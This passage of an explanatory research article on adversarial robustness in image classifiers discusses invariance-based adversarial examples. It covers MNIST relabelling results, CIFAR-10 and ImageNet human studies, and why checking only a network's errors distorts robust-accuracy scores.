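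The first two rows show that, as before, adversarial training made a newly trained network worse at recognising digits with a new label. In the next two, people's labels raised the score on relabelled digits from 57.9% to 67.0%, while the algorithm's labels more than halved it.

Mixing both kinds of image gave the best compromise, though adversarial training still did better on ordinary attacks and standard training did better on relabelled digits. Rauter and colleagues calculate that mixing is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of attacks change the label. I would treat the exact figures cautiously because the tests used 100 attacked images of each kind and scores swung widely during training. The mixed network had earlier reached 87% and 76%.

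### How much of this applies to photographs

Nobody seems to have repeated the MNIST study on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at the usual budgets. Aligning and blending two digits works because they are bright strokes on a dark background. Doing the same with a horse and a ship would produce a jumbled image. The MNIST budgets are also far larger. A budget of 0.4 lets each pixel change by up to 102 levels out of 255, compared with eight for CIFAR-10.

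There is still good reason to think the problem exists on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 284 attacked images to be deceptive, and each lies within 8/255 of a clean test image. A network with 100% robust accuracy would have to give all of them their original labels, which would be about 284 mistakes if those judgements are right. It would be easy to run other leading networks on these images and count how often they still give the original label. This would measure the failure on photographs for the first time.

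Tramèr and colleagues thought some CIFAR-10 defences might already be too invariant, because those defences were designed to be robust at 32/255, where a perturbation can blend one class into another. They offered no human data on those defences.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) ran the closest human study of photographs, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. Their method starts with a photograph, of a cup for example, and searches for a picture that differs from it as much as possible while keeping the network's response for "cup" about the same. They measured the difference in the pixel values, the output of a middle layer of the network or the output of a deep layer. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while doing so in the middle layer changed texture and colour, and in the deep layer changed things like viewpoint.

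Twenty-five online participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among 12 ImageNet classes. They recognised pictures made with a robust ResNet-50 significantly more often than those made with a standard one. Recognition of the robust network's pictures was best when the differences were in the pixels and worst when they were in the deep layer. The standard network's pictures were easiest to recognise when the differences were in the deep layer, so the robust network's advantage shrank with depth.

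This result is compatible with the MNIST result, in which robust networks did worse than standard ones, because the two studies tested different abilities. The MNIST study made small changes that mattered to people and tested whether networks' answers changed too. Tausani and colleagues made very large changes that did not alter the network's answer and tested whether people's answers also stayed the same.

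The study also can't show how often a benchmark gives undeserved credit. It set no limit on the size of the change, and in a related test the pictures ended up further from their starting points than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. People had no "cannot tell" button, so those who answered wrongly may have seen a different object or none. Only a different object would make the picture an invariance-based adversarial example under the definition that Tramèr and colleagues use. The robust network was also trained with an ℓ2 budget, while most benchmarks use an ℓ∞ budget. The deep-layer pictures for a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget were no harder to recognise, but only other networks, not people, judged them.

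*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers more evidence that networks keep a label where people would not. The study started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident of a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. The network therefore assigns labels confidently to a vast range of images in which people see nothing. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones assigned labels confidently to a narrower range, though it was still far wider than that of real photographs. This again suggests that robust training reduces some kinds of excessive invariance while increasing the kind that matters within a perturbation budget.

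### Why checking the errors isn't enough

A human check that covers only images where the network's answer differs from the original label, like the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, misses images where the network wrongly keeps that label. If an attack produced 1,000 images and the network kept the original label for 700, people would need to label those 700 as well to find such cases.

| What people see | Network gave the original label | Network gave another answer |
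|---|---|---|
| The original class | 630 | 220 |
| A new class | 40 | 50, including 30 where the network agrees with people |
| Nothing recognisable | 30 | 30 |

The benchmark reports 70%. A team that checks only the errors removes 80 invalid images and reports 700 ÷ 920, or 76.1%. Also removing the 70 invalid images that were scored as correct gives 630 ÷ 850, or 74.1%. If the team scores every recognisable image against people's labels, the network is right on 660 of 940, or 70.2%. In this example the two distortions almost cancel, so checking only the errors gives a less accurate score than not checking at all.

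Labelling the images that the network got "right" would still miss many failures of this kind. AutoAttack searches for images that change the network's answer, so it produces an image with a new label and an unchanged answer only by accident.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy problem in which a classifier must tell whether a point lies on an inner or an outer sphere, but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until most of what marks it as outer is in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer changes to "inner". An attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates, and the answer stays "inner". Ignoring those coordinates causes both failures, but a search for changed answers finds only the first, so every inner point appears perfectly robust.

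Finding perturbed photographs that change people's answers but not the network's would take a separate attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggest making such images with a network trained to resist only very small perturbations. People would then have to confirm each new label, as they did for the digits.
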